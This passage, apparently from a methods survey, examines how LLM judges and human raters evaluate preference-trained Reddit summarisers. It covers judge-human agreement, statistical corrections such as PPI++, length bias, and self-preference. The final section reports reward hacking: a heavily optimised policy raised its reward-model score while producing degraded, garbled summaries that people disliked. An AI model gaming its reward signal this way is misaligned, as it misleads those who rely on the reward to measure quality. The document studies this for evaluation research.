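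|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement from always picking the side people preferred | 58% | 57% | 83% |
| Kappa, GPT-4 (simple) and a person | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Kappa, GPT-4 (concise) and a person | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Kappa, two people | 0.28 | not measured | 0.54 |

These values are approximate. Rounding in the published percentages could alone put the 0.40 anywhere from 0.36 to 0.43, and the small samples add a standard error of roughly 0.1 to each kappa. Even so, after correction for chance, GPT-4's 85% agreement on PPO at temperature 1 looks much less impressive, and hardly better than its 67% on DPO. Two people may also have agreed with each other more closely on PPO than GPT-4 did with them, by more than the raw figures of 87% and 85% suggest.

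Kappa doesn't show direction either. GPT-4's kappa was highest for the supervised model, where its win rate was furthest from the human one.

### Current judges on summaries

In the best-known early result on LLM judges, Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) still cites this figure. Soumik's newer tests on MT-Bench found lower agreement, at most 71%, though they included pairs that people had labelled as ties. Both results are limited evidence of how well LLM judges agree with people about summaries.

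*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* had five models and crowd workers judge the same sets of six summaries from 2026. Each set makes 15 pairs, and the table gives the share of pairs on which a model's preference matched that of the majority of the three workers.

| Judge | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 82.5% | 78.3% | 75.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 81.7% | 76.8% | 77.6% |
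| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 81.5% | 73.4% | 75.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.8% | 77.5% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 79.2% | 76.8% | 71.5% | 72.2% |

The judges matched people best on informativeness, meaning how much of the important content a summary includes, and less well on how it reads. Judges have probably improved since GPT-4 scored 67% on DPO, but comparing the figures directly exaggerates the improvement. The newer judges had the easier task of matching a majority of three people, while GPT-4 had to match individuals. Many of their pairs also included a human summary, which usually won. On informativeness, a judge that always picked the human summary and guessed on the other pairs would score around 57%.

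People and LLM judges both preferred the human summaries, but the judges did so more often. The paper suggests that the judges apply the criteria more uniformly than individual raters do. Similarly, in the example at the start of this section, a perfectly consistent judge turns a 60% preference into a 100% win rate. The judges' win rates also came from the average rankings of four models, which would make them more consistent still.

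None of these sources was a Reddit post, and six summaries by different writers probably vary more than summaries by two versions of one policy. So agreement could well be lower on the close comparisons in a typical method paper.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Few teams can pay people to judge thousands of summaries, but many could afford a hundred or two. If the LLM judge rates the same sample, the team can measure the judge's errors and use them to correct the win rate it gives on a much larger set of posts.

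One correction uses the judge's error rates in each direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt it from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the judge picks the tested model when a person does, and $q_0$ the chance that it picks the baseline when a person does. If the true win rate is $W$, the judge will on average report

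$$p=Wq_1+(1-W)(1-q_0),\qquad\text{so}\qquad W=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

In the DPO study, people chose the supervised model in 43% of comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed in 27 of those 43 points, so $q_1$ is 0.63. They chose PPO in the other 57%, and GPT-4 agreed in 52 of those points, so $q_0$ is 0.91. GPT-4 chose the supervised model in 32% of comparisons. Putting these values into the formula necessarily gives back 43%, because $q_1$ and $q_0$ came from the same judgments. In practice, a team would estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ on labelled posts and apply them to new ones.

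Prediction-powered inference is simpler. It adds the average gap between people and the judge on the labelled posts to the judge's win rate on the larger set. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends a refinement called PPI++:

$$\hat W = W_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\,(p_{\text{large}}-p_{\text{labelled}}).$$

$W_{\text{labelled}}$ is the human win rate on the labelled posts, and the two $p$ terms are the judge's win rates on the large and labelled sets. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda=0$ leaves out the judge's verdicts. PPI++ sets $\lambda$ to minimise the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

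Suppose GPT-4 had judged another 1,000 posts and again chosen the supervised model on 32% of them. With the 122 human judgments as the labelled sample, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Estimated win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, 1,000 posts | 32% | 1.5 points |
| People alone, 122 judgments | 43% | 4.5 points |
| Correction by error rates | 43% | 7.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 43% | 4.3 points |
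| PPI++ | 43% | 3.8 points |

GPT-4 alone gives by far the smallest standard error, but its estimate is 11 points below the human one. Using more posts would reduce the standard error without removing this bias. The correction by error rates removes the bias, but dividing by $q_0+q_1-1$ magnifies the noise so much that the team would do better to use the human labels alone. PPI++ improves slightly on the human labels, with the thousand GPT-4 verdicts here helping about as much as 50 more human judgments would.

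Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when their correction gives a better estimate than using the same human labels alone. If a judge is equally accurate in both directions and has unlimited posts to judge, its accuracy must be above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini did meet the condition on AlpacaEval, so the task matters as well as the judge. The condition looks very hard to meet for close pairs of Reddit summaries, since people agree with each other on these only 60% to 75% of the time.

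The correction worked as intended on Chatbot Arena. Lee, Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge six chatbots and estimated its error rates from a random tenth of the human votes. The correction brought the average bias close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, and an interval that wide around DPO's 61% would include PPO's 57%.

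### When error rates differ between systems

The correction by error rates seems to let a team measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every new system, which would save a lot of labelling. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that, provided $q_1$ and $q_0$ stay the same, the correction remains unbiased when the new system's true win rate differs from the one in the labelled sample, whereas prediction-powered inference does not.

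They did not stay the same in the DPO study. These are GPT-4's rates with the concise prompt, worked out as before.

| Tested model | GPT-4 agrees when people chose the tested model | GPT-4 agrees when people chose PPO at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68% | 65% |
| Supervised model | 63% | 91% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 41% | 94% |

The 41% comes from only about 34 judgments, but the difference between 65% and 91% is too large to be due to chance. If the team had measured GPT-4's error rates on the supervised model and used them to correct DPO's win rate of 54%, the result would have been 84%, whereas people gave DPO 58%. Correcting the supervised model's 32% with the error rates measured on DPO would have given a win rate below zero.

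The likely reason is that a judge's errors depend on how close each pair is as well as on which side won. When a weak system beats a strong one, it probably wins narrowly, and a judge most easily misses narrow wins. DPO and PPO were closer in quality, so GPT-4 faced difficult judgments whichever one won. If so, error rates will differ whenever two systems differ much in strength, even if the judge has no bias towards either.

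Fiedler shows that an LLM judge can reverse a comparison between two models when it marks one model's answers less accurately than the other's. The test used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and the judge marked each answer right or wrong, but the same arithmetic applies to win rates. On biology questions, the true accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points higher than that of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

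| Method | Gemma's estimated lead |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 points |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 points |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points |

Correcting with shared error rates gave a much worse result than no correction, with a 95% interval of −49 to −19 points when the true difference was positive. Using separate error rates removed this false certainty, but the interval was more than 100 points wide. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. On mathematics questions, where the models were practically tied and the judge marked both reasonably well, PPI++ came within about a point of the truth, while shared error rates still wrongly gave Qwen a clear lead.

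Fiedler measures a judge's quality as $J=q_0+q_1-1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When systems are assumed to share error rates, any mismatch is divided by $J$, so a weak judge magnifies it. In the DPO study, $J$ was about 0.34 for DPO, 0.54 for the supervised model and 0.35 for PPO at temperature 1. Fiedler advises collecting human labels for each system separately and reporting both error rates, $J$, and the difference in $J$ between systems, all with confidence intervals. A paper should also state whether it corrected its win rates and how many labels it used. If $J$ is low or differs much between systems, the paper should make weaker claims, and should not choose a correction because it gives the most favourable result.

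Few results on TL;DR come with enough human labels to correct the LLM judge's win rates. Rafailov and colleagues published more labels than most, but their volunteers compared every system with PPO at temperature 0. The headline win rates of 61% and 57% are against the reference summaries, and the study has no human judgments of those pairs.

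## Summary length and the win rate

Preference-trained summarisers usually write longer summaries than the supervised models they started from, and judges tend to choose the longer of two summaries. Part of a high win rate may therefore come from length. Length bias is a preference for longer summaries beyond what their extra content justifies. It is hard to measure because longer summaries often cover more of the post.

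### How preference training lengthens summaries

On Reddit posts, Lee and colleagues report average lengths of 164 characters for their RLAIF policy, 161 for their RLHF policy and 132 for the supervised model. The difference of roughly 30 characters is five or six words, which is a lot in a summary of one or two sentences. The averages exclude the extra full stops and spaces that the two policies often added at the end, because the team removed them before showing the summaries to people.

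Stiennon and colleagues also found that preference training lengthened summaries of news articles, from an average of 127 to 175 characters for the 6.7B model and from 138 to 166 for the 1.3B model. They acknowledge that length could account for much of their models' improvement.

The human choices used for training favour longer summaries only slightly. Huang and colleagues found that the median preferred summary in OpenAI's comparisons has 32 tokens and the median rejected one has 30. The table shows how often OpenAI's labelers and its 6.7B reward model chose the longer of two summaries written by the same model.

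| Source of both summaries | Labelers chose the longer | Reward model chose the longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 54.4% | 54.3% |
| 6.7B supervised model | 56.9% | 60.3% |
| 6.7B preference-trained model | 55.8% | 59.8% |
| 6.7B model fine-tuned on CNN/DM | 62.4% | 64.7% |

Only the gap for the 6.7B supervised model is clearly larger than chance would produce. A bigger difference appeared in a test where labelers edited summaries to improve them and other labelers compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. When the edit made the summary longer, people and the reward model both preferred the edited version 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time and the reward model 66%. (The paper's main text gives 76.4% and 62.6%.) People also chose the shortened versions less often than the lengthened ones, but that may be because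 adding a missing fact improves a summary more than cutting a few words does.

Stiennon and colleagues also had the reward model score a post's title against the same title written twice. The 6.7B model scored the repeated title higher 42% of the time, although the repetition added no information.

PPO can make a model's outputs consistently longer even when the reward model only slightly favours length. But preference training doesn't always lengthen a model's output. In chatbot experiments by Li and colleagues, DPO made a small Llama model's answers slightly longer with one set of training data and slightly shorter with another.

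### Estimating the win rate at equal length

A length-controlled win rate is an estimate of how often a system would win if both summaries were equally long. Stiennon and colleagues calculate it with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Their regression predicts which summary a person will prefer from the identity of the two systems and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. In symbols, such a model is

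$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\left(\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma\log\frac{L_A}{L_B}\right).$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are scores for the two systems, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the length effect. The regression can separate the length effect from the system scores because A's summary is much longer than B's on some posts and about the same length or shorter on others. The change in A's win rate across those posts determines $\gamma$, and the system scores account for the rest of A's advantage.

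The last step is to set the two lengths equal. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the length term disappears and the prediction becomes $\sigma(\theta_A-\theta_B)$.

Suppose the fitted difference between the system scores is 0.45 and $\gamma$ is 2.75. If A's summary is 22% longer than B's, the log ratio is 0.2 and the length term is 0.55. The total is 1.0, which gives A a 73% chance of winning. If the summaries were the same length, the total would be 0.45 and A's chance would be 61%.

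Lee and colleagues fit a simpler version, a separate regression for each pair of policies with the plain ratio of the lengths as the only input. They then use the prediction at a ratio of 1.

Using the plain length ratio instead of its logarithm can bias the correction against the system whose length is the numerator. If A's summary is twice as long as B's, the ratio is 1 above the neutral value, but if it is half as long, the ratio is only 0.5 below. Suppose two identical systems are compared. On half the posts A writes 100 characters and B writes 150, on the other half the lengths are reversed, and judges choose the longer summary 60% of the time. Each system wins 50% overall, and a regression on the log ratio also gives 50% at equal length. A regression on the plain ratio gives 48% to the system whose length is the numerator. Lee and colleagues use the length of the first policy in each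 comparison as the numerator, so their correction may slightly underestimate that policy's win rate.

### What the correction did to published results

These are Lee and colleagues' results for Reddit summaries, all from human judges. The last column gives the share of the advantage that disappears at equal length, calculated after converting both win rates to log-odds, the scale the regression uses.

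| Comparison | Win rate | At equal length | Share of advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF against supervised | 73% | 61% | 55% |
| RLAIF against supervised | 71% | 59% | 59% |
| RLAIF with a small AI labeler, against supervised | 68% | 59% | 52% |
| Small AI labeler's scores used directly as the reward, against supervised | 74% | 65% | 41% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | no advantage |

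For RLHF, 73% corresponds to log-odds of $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or 0.99, and 61% to 0.45. The difference, 0.55, is about 55% of the original advantage, so by this estimate length accounts for slightly more than half of RLHF's lead over the supervised model. Because the published percentages are rounded, the share could be anywhere from 52% to 58%.

The correction also changes how the methods compare. RLAIF with a large labeler had a win rate 3 points higher than RLAIF with a small one, but at equal length both win 59% of the time, so the larger labeler's advantage may have come only from longer summaries. In the direct comparison between RLAIF and RLHF, the correction is larger than expected. It removed 3 points, although the average lengths differ by only 2%, which would account for about 1 point if length had the same effect as in the earlier example. The plain ratio may explain the rest of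 the change, or the rest may be noise.

Length mattered much less in the same paper's tests on helpful dialogue, where RLHF's win rate over the supervised model fell only from 64% to 61%. But on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, Lee and colleagues found that neither RLHF nor RLAIF meaningfully improved on the supervised model after the correction.

In the 2020 study, controlling for length lowered the 6.7B preference-trained model's win rate against the reference summaries by about 5 points, to about 65%. This removed roughly a quarter of its advantage in log-odds. Length explained about a third of the gap between this model and the supervised model of the same size. The preference-trained model did better than the supervised model across the whole range of summary lengths that Stiennon and colleagues plotted.

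Effects of this size matter when win rates are close, such as DPO's 61% and PPO's 57% against the references, a gap of 0.165 in log-odds. If length had the same effect there as in the example above, a 6% difference in length, or about two words, could explain the whole gap if DPO's summaries were the longer ones. GPT-4 judged those summaries with a prompt that asked for concision, so the real effect of length was probably different. But a four-point lead is hard to interpret without the average lengths.

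### Length and LLM judges

Rafailov and colleagues reworded their judging prompt because GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries. Huang and colleagues studied length more systematically, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, and found that models with longer summaries on average had higher win rates. They then compared summaries that were equally long relative to the reference. PPO still beat the supervised model at every length, but its win rate also rose as its summaries got longer.

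One of their experiments changed summary length by accident. It tested reward whitening, an optional step in PPO that rescales the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and won less often, but at any given length they did about as well as models trained without it. Whitening therefore seems to have lowered the win rate only by making the summaries shorter.

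Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the link between summary length and win rate. GPT-3.5 may favour longer summaries regardless of quality, or longer summaries may really be better. Their plots can't distinguish between the two, especially as they prompted the judge to consider coverage.

To separate length from content, Soumik built 50 pairs in which one chatbot answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. A judge without length bias should call these ties or slightly prefer the short answer. Llama 3.3-70B preferred the padded answer by a net 22 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 20 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the short answer by a net 6 pairs, which could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, so the two Gemini judges' preference may partly reflect a style similar to their own.

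In 25 other pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer between 88% and 100% of the time. They could therefore recognise when length was useful, but three of them also rewarded length that added nothing. None of the debiasing methods Soumik tested reliably reduced the bias across models. The rubric in those tests covered completeness but not concision.

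The GPT-4o result is the most relevant to recent work on TL;DR because GPT-4o is a common judge there. The result is mildly reassuring, but nearly tripling the length of a chatbot answer with filler is very different from adding six words to a Reddit summary.

### Are gains from length spurious?

The case against counting these gains as better summarising goes as follows:

1. Preference-trained models write longer summaries than the baselines they are compared with.
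2. Judges choose longer summaries more often, even when the same system wrote both.
3. Part of the trained models' win rate therefore comes from length.
4. Judges give the extra length more credit than its content deserves.
5. That part of the win rate therefore doesn't reflect better summarising.

The evidence on TL;DR supports the claims about longer summaries and judges' choices. The claim that judges give length too much credit is less well supported. Tests with repeated titles and padded answers support it for a reward model and some LLM judges, because the added text was worthless. The evidence about people is much weaker. They chose longer summaries in ordinary comparisons, where the longer one often contained more information. They also disliked the summaries of an overoptimised policy, which Stiennon and colleagues describe as long and low in quality, so length alone was not enough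 to make people prefer a summary.

#### When the extra words carry content

Huang and colleagues print several summaries of a post by a 22-year-old who has been with a girlfriend for five years and now has strong feelings for a friend. A 1B supervised model's 18-word summary said the poster had feelings for a friend and didn't know how to get them "out of my head", but it left out the girlfriend. The PPO model's 31-word summary included the girlfriend, the five years and a request for advice. A judge who prefers the PPO summary isn't showing length bias, because the extra words contain the main conflict in the post.

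The poster's own 19-word summary covers the long relationship, the other person, the admission and the wish for the feelings to go away. The PPO summary leaves out the admission and uses words on being "completely lost". A 6.9B reward model still scored the PPO summary 4.5 points higher, which amounts to predicting that a labeler would choose it 99% of the time. Some readers would prefer it for its clear sentences, but each summary includes something the other lacks, so that prediction is far too confident.

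A length-controlled win rate doesn't measure whether extra words are useful. Suppose a judge compares summaries only by the number of key facts they contain, and both models need ten tokens for each fact. The trained model averages four facts in 40 tokens, and the supervised model three facts in 30. The judge has no length bias, but longer summaries contain more facts and win more often. The regression therefore attributes the trained model's whole advantage to length, and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

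The 50% figure is suitable for comparing the quality of the models' summaries at equal length, but not for judging whose summaries readers would prefer overall. The fall from 73% to 61% for RLHF combines any excessive preference for length with the real value of the extra content, so it doesn't measure length bias alone. If the regression is otherwise sound, the bias accounts for at most the whole fall, and probably less.

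#### One length effect for every system

Stiennon and colleagues' regression for Reddit summaries uses a single length effect for all systems. If one system uses extra words for facts and another for filler, adjusting for length this way lowers the first system's win rate too much and the second's too little. Lee and colleagues fit a separate regression for each comparison, so the effect can differ between comparisons, but each regression still assumes the same effect for both systems in the pair.

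The 2020 news results suggest that the effect of length varies a great deal. Stiennon and colleagues used fitted lines to compare lead-3 with the references, and the lines for other systems have very different slopes.

| Source of the news summaries | Average length in characters | Average score | Gain per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B model, preference-trained on Reddit | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |
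| 6.7B model, preference-trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on CNN/DM | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |

If the 6.7B preference-trained model's summaries were lengthened to the references' 314 characters, and their score rose with length at the model's own rate, they would gain 1.21 points and score 6.46, far above the references. At the references' rate, they would gain only 0.19 points and score 5.44, just below the references.

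Neither estimate is reliable, because the model wrote almost nothing of that length. Its summary lengths had a standard deviation of 30 characters, so 314 characters is more than four standard deviations above its average. A regression can produce a prediction at equal length even when the data contain hardly any such pairs. This is less of a problem on TL;DR, where the systems' lengths overlap much more.

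#### When the task sets the length

Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. A model that uses most of that allowance to include more of the post is doing what they asked. They explain that their models wrote longer summaries because labelers preferred them within the limit, whereas the supervised model had instead learned to imitate the posters' typical length. For this task, the uncorrected win rate is arguably fairer than the length-controlled one. If the task were to write a one-line preview, the extra words would be a fault, and even the length-controlled win rate would overstate the quality of a model that couldn't keep to one line.

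### Caps, prompts, matching and training

Some researchers limit length directly instead of correcting for it afterwards. Li and colleagues told their models to write fewer than 48 words, and counted any summary over 48 words as a loss, regardless of GPT-4o's verdict. This limit is looser than OpenAI's, since many words take more than one token.

A cap is easy to apply and makes the length requirement explicit, but it doesn't correct length bias below the limit. A 46-word summary can still beat a 30-word one because it is longer. The cap also ranks a 49-word summary below anything shorter. If a method's summaries were better 70% of the time but exceeded the limit on a random 10% of posts, its win rate would be 63%. Li and colleagues' own method beat its nearest rival by 8.6 points on TL;DR, and some of that lead could come from exceeding the limit less often.

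A concision prompt lets the LLM judge decide how to weigh length against content. It takes no extra work, and a long summary can still win if the extra content is good enough. But researchers need human judgments to find out whether the wording corrects for length too little or too much. In Rafailov and colleagues' study, the wording changed whether DPO or PPO came out ahead.

Researchers can also compare only summaries of similar length, as in the plots by Stiennon and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. This avoids assuming a mathematical form for the length effect, but it shrinks the sample. If only 200 of 1,000 posts have summaries of similar length, the standard error of a 61% win rate rises from 1.5 to 3.4 points. Those posts may also be unusual, such as ones on which the supervised model happened to write a lot. Like the regression, matching removes the benefit of useful extra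 content along with any bias.

#### Limiting length during training

Lee and colleagues think it would be more principled to train all policies to write summaries of similar length, by adding a term to the training loss. OpenAI's policies already had a hard length limit. Huang and colleagues noticed that the original model's summaries always ended within 48 tokens, and suspect that OpenAI gave a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that did not. Such a penalty prevents overruns, but a policy can still gain reward by writing summaries close to the limit.

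The choice of padding token is a smaller detail that can also make outputs run on. Many training programs use the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill the empty space after it. If the program ignores that token when it calculates the loss, the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used separate tokens, and their trained models learned to end their summaries.

Researchers have mostly tried to reduce DPO's length bias by changing how much each token counts. DPO's loss adds up a log ratio for every token, so a long answer contributes more terms than a short one. Li and colleagues argue that this causes the bias because preferred answers are usually longer. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the data they used to train Llama-3-8B, the preferred answers were on average 29 tokens shorter than the rejected ones, and DPO still made the model's answers 14% longer.

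They compared several of these variants on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The benchmark reports a length-controlled win rate, using a method that Soumik notes was introduced by Dubois and colleagues in 2024. The method estimates how much the length difference affects each verdict, then sets that difference to zero.

| Training method | How tokens count in the loss | Change in length from the original model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
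|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | All tokens count fully | +14% | 51.5% | 48.1% |
| SimPO | Averaged over each answer | −8% | 40.7% | 47.6% |
| SamPO | Equal numbers from both answers, sampled at random | −5% | 46.3% | 52.2% |
| LDDPO | Less weight on the part of an answer that exceeds the shorter one | +7% | 51.7% | 52.1% |
| OTPO, Li and colleagues' method | Equal total weight, mostly on tokens with similar meanings in both answers | −6% | 47.6% | 53.4% |

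DPO is 5 points ahead of SamPO on the ordinary win rate but 4 points behind on the length-controlled one. These figures are for long chatbot answers, so they don't carry over to Reddit summaries, but the same reversal could happen in any comparison where only one training method limits length.

Another variant, length-regularised DPO, adds a term to the loss that depends on the difference in length between the two answers. When Li and colleagues used it to train the same model on a different dataset, the model's answers became 13% shorter. The ordinary win rate stayed at 22.5%, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 28.2%.

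## Judges that share the trained model's preferences

Every judge makes mistakes, but these mistakes do the least harm when they are unrelated to the model being tested. An LLM judge may favour text that resembles its own writing, or the tested model may have been trained on the same preferences that the judge applies, including the mistaken ones. In either case, the win rate can rise without any improvement in the summaries.

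### When a judge compares its own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it, or a model like it, wrote, beyond what the quality of the text explains. A judge can therefore choose its own summaries most of the time without having this bias. If GPT-4 writes better summaries than Llama 2, a fair judge will usually choose GPT-4's, even when the judge is GPT-4 itself.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models favour their own news summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 1,000 articles from CNN/DM and 1,000 from XSUM, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of the other models and the human references, without being told who wrote them. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice on 25%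 of pairs and Llama 2's on 89%, so the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over both orders. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was a human-written one.

Nobody rated the quality of these summaries, which Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, so their evidence of bias is indirect. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average probability of 60%, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own with a probability of 55%. If the two judged by the same standard, these would add up to 100%. The measured sums were above 100% for every pair of models, so on some articles each model must have preferred its own summary. This could happen without either model favouring a summary because it wrote it, since models with different standards for what belongs in a summary will each prefer their own, but the effect on a win rate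 would be the same.

The team also tested whether the models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 correctly picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and across the fine-tuned models self-preference rose roughly in line with self-recognition. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, followed the same trend. This supports the idea that recognition causes the preference, but doesn't prove it.

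Hiding which model wrote each answer seems to offer little protection against self-preference. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer, which controls for quality better than counting wins. Judges still favoured their own answers when authorship was hidden, and revealing it reduced the effect by only about 8%. The judges were apparently responding to the text itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines a model's response style and the data used in its later training as possible sources of this preference.

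Self-preference also varies widely between models. *UDA* (2025) compared judges on the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard and found that, relative to other judges, some overrated their own answers by as much as 90% and some underrated theirs by up to 38%, so it isn't safe to apply a correction measured on one judge to another.

### Favouritism or a hard choice?

A model that writes a poor summary of a difficult article may also struggle to judge other summaries of it. If it guesses, it will choose its own inferior summary half the time and look biased. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took cases where the judge's own summary was worse than the alternative, replaced it with another model's summary that was also worse, and asked the judge again. Self-preference is then the difference

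$$\Delta = P(\text{judge picks its own inferior summary})-P(\text{judge picks another model's inferior summary}).$$

They repeated the news experiment with GPT-5 deciding which summaries were inferior. The third column here is worked out from their published differences.

| Judge and articles | Picks its own inferior summary | Picks another model's inferior summary | Difference | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
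| GPT-4, CNN/DM | 49% | 67% | −18 points | 59 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DM | 47% | 69% | −22 points | 114 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47% | 70% | −23 points | 104 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 50% | 70% | −20 points | 173 |

Both judges chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, which would have looked like strong self-preference without the control. But they chose other models' inferior summaries more often. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself, because the matching ensures only that both summaries lost to the same alternative, and the other model's summary may have lost by less. GPT-5 also comes from the same company as both judges and may share some of their preferences. Still, the experiment removes most of the support for self-preference on these news summaries.

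Across all the tasks that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. That excess was clear in some cases, such as on AlpacaEval's chatbot instructions, where a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model favoured its own inferior answers by about 12 points.

This control can't detect a general preference for machine-written text, because the replacement summary is also machine-written and would benefit equally. On TL;DR, that preference matters more than strict self-preference, because GPT-4 rarely judges its own summaries but often compares a machine's summary with a Reddit user's.

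### Overlap with the human summary

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how LLM judges choose between human and machine summaries. They kept only articles whose human summaries were 95 to 105 words long, which left 286 from CNN/DM and 276 from WikiSum. Five models wrote summaries of about 100 words. Nine judges, mostly open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, compared these with the human summaries in both orders, giving over 94,000 judgments. If a judge's choice changed with the order, the team recorded a tie and noted which position the judge had favoured.

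They measured overlap as the average of two ROUGE scores and two scores from BLEU, another measure of shared wording. The machine summaries all scored below 0.55, so to cover higher values, they had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping as many long phrases as possible.

The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. All but the smallest judge, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, chose the machine summary more often as overlap fell. For Mistral's 7B model, the share of machine wins dropped below 25% once overlap passed 0.5. The order of the summaries mattered more as overlap rose, with larger judges tending to choose the last summary and smaller ones the first.

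These trends alone don't establish a bias. When two summaries have nearly the same wording, even a fair judge has little reason to prefer either, so its preference would weaken as overlap rose. The summaries with the highest overlap were also rewrites of the human ones, with much the same content. The more important question is why the machine summary won so consistently when the two differed.

The machine summary may have been better. People also found many CNN/DM references worse than machine summaries. A poor reference would share fewer words with a good summary, so even a fair judge could favour the machine summary more often when the two overlap less. Fang and colleagues can't distinguish this from bias because they collected no human ratings of their pairs. Their best evidence for bias is that the pattern held even for summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, which probably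 weren't much better than the human ones.

LLM judges do not always reject human writing. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, much stronger judges preferred carefully written human summaries even more often than people did.

Reddit references could be more vulnerable to a style bias. For example, the poster with feelings for a friend wrote "long relationship; fell in love with an other person; admitted it". A judge may mark that down for looking careless, although it covers the main events.

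### What this does to win rates

Suppose a judge picks the machine summary regardless of content on a share $m$ of posts and judges the rest fairly. If the true win rate against the references is $W$, the measured one is

$$W_{\text{measured}}=m+(1-m)W.$$

If $m$ were 10%, DPO's measured 61% would then mean a true win rate of 57%, and PPO's 57% would mean 52%. If $m$ were 20%, the true rates would be 51% for DPO and 46% for PPO. DPO stays ahead of PPO in both cases, but with the larger bias PPO no longer beats the Reddit users.

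These values of $m$ are invented, and trained models could beat the references without such a bias, since people have also preferred the models' summaries. But the bias is a reason to distrust the exact win rate an LLM judge gives a model against human-written summaries, especially when that rate is close to 50%.

Leaving out self-judgments removes only the comparisons in which the judge wrote one of the summaries. A judge may still favour summaries from related models, or machine prose in general. Using judges from several companies would reduce the first bias, but not a preference that all the judges share. Comparing two policies directly avoids the human-versus-machine problem, because both summaries are machine-written. The best check on a claim that a model beats human writers is to have people judge some of the same pairs.

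### When reward rises and preference falls

Training can also make the judge and the policy similar. Preference training pushes the policy towards summaries that a reward model scores highly, including those it overrates.

Stiennon and colleagues showed this in 2020 with an earlier version of their reward model. They trained policies against it with different penalties for drifting from the supervised model, and had labelers compare the results with the reference summaries. With light optimisation, labelers liked the summaries more. With heavier optimisation, their preference fell although the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually reward and human preference were negatively correlated.

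One heavily optimised policy had an average log ratio of about 250, compared with 18 for the finished 1.3B policy. In his own summary, one poster wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's version began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and continued with a plea for help that included swearing. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend used many of the same phrases. The summaries kept the rough gist of each post, but no labeler would have asked for this style.

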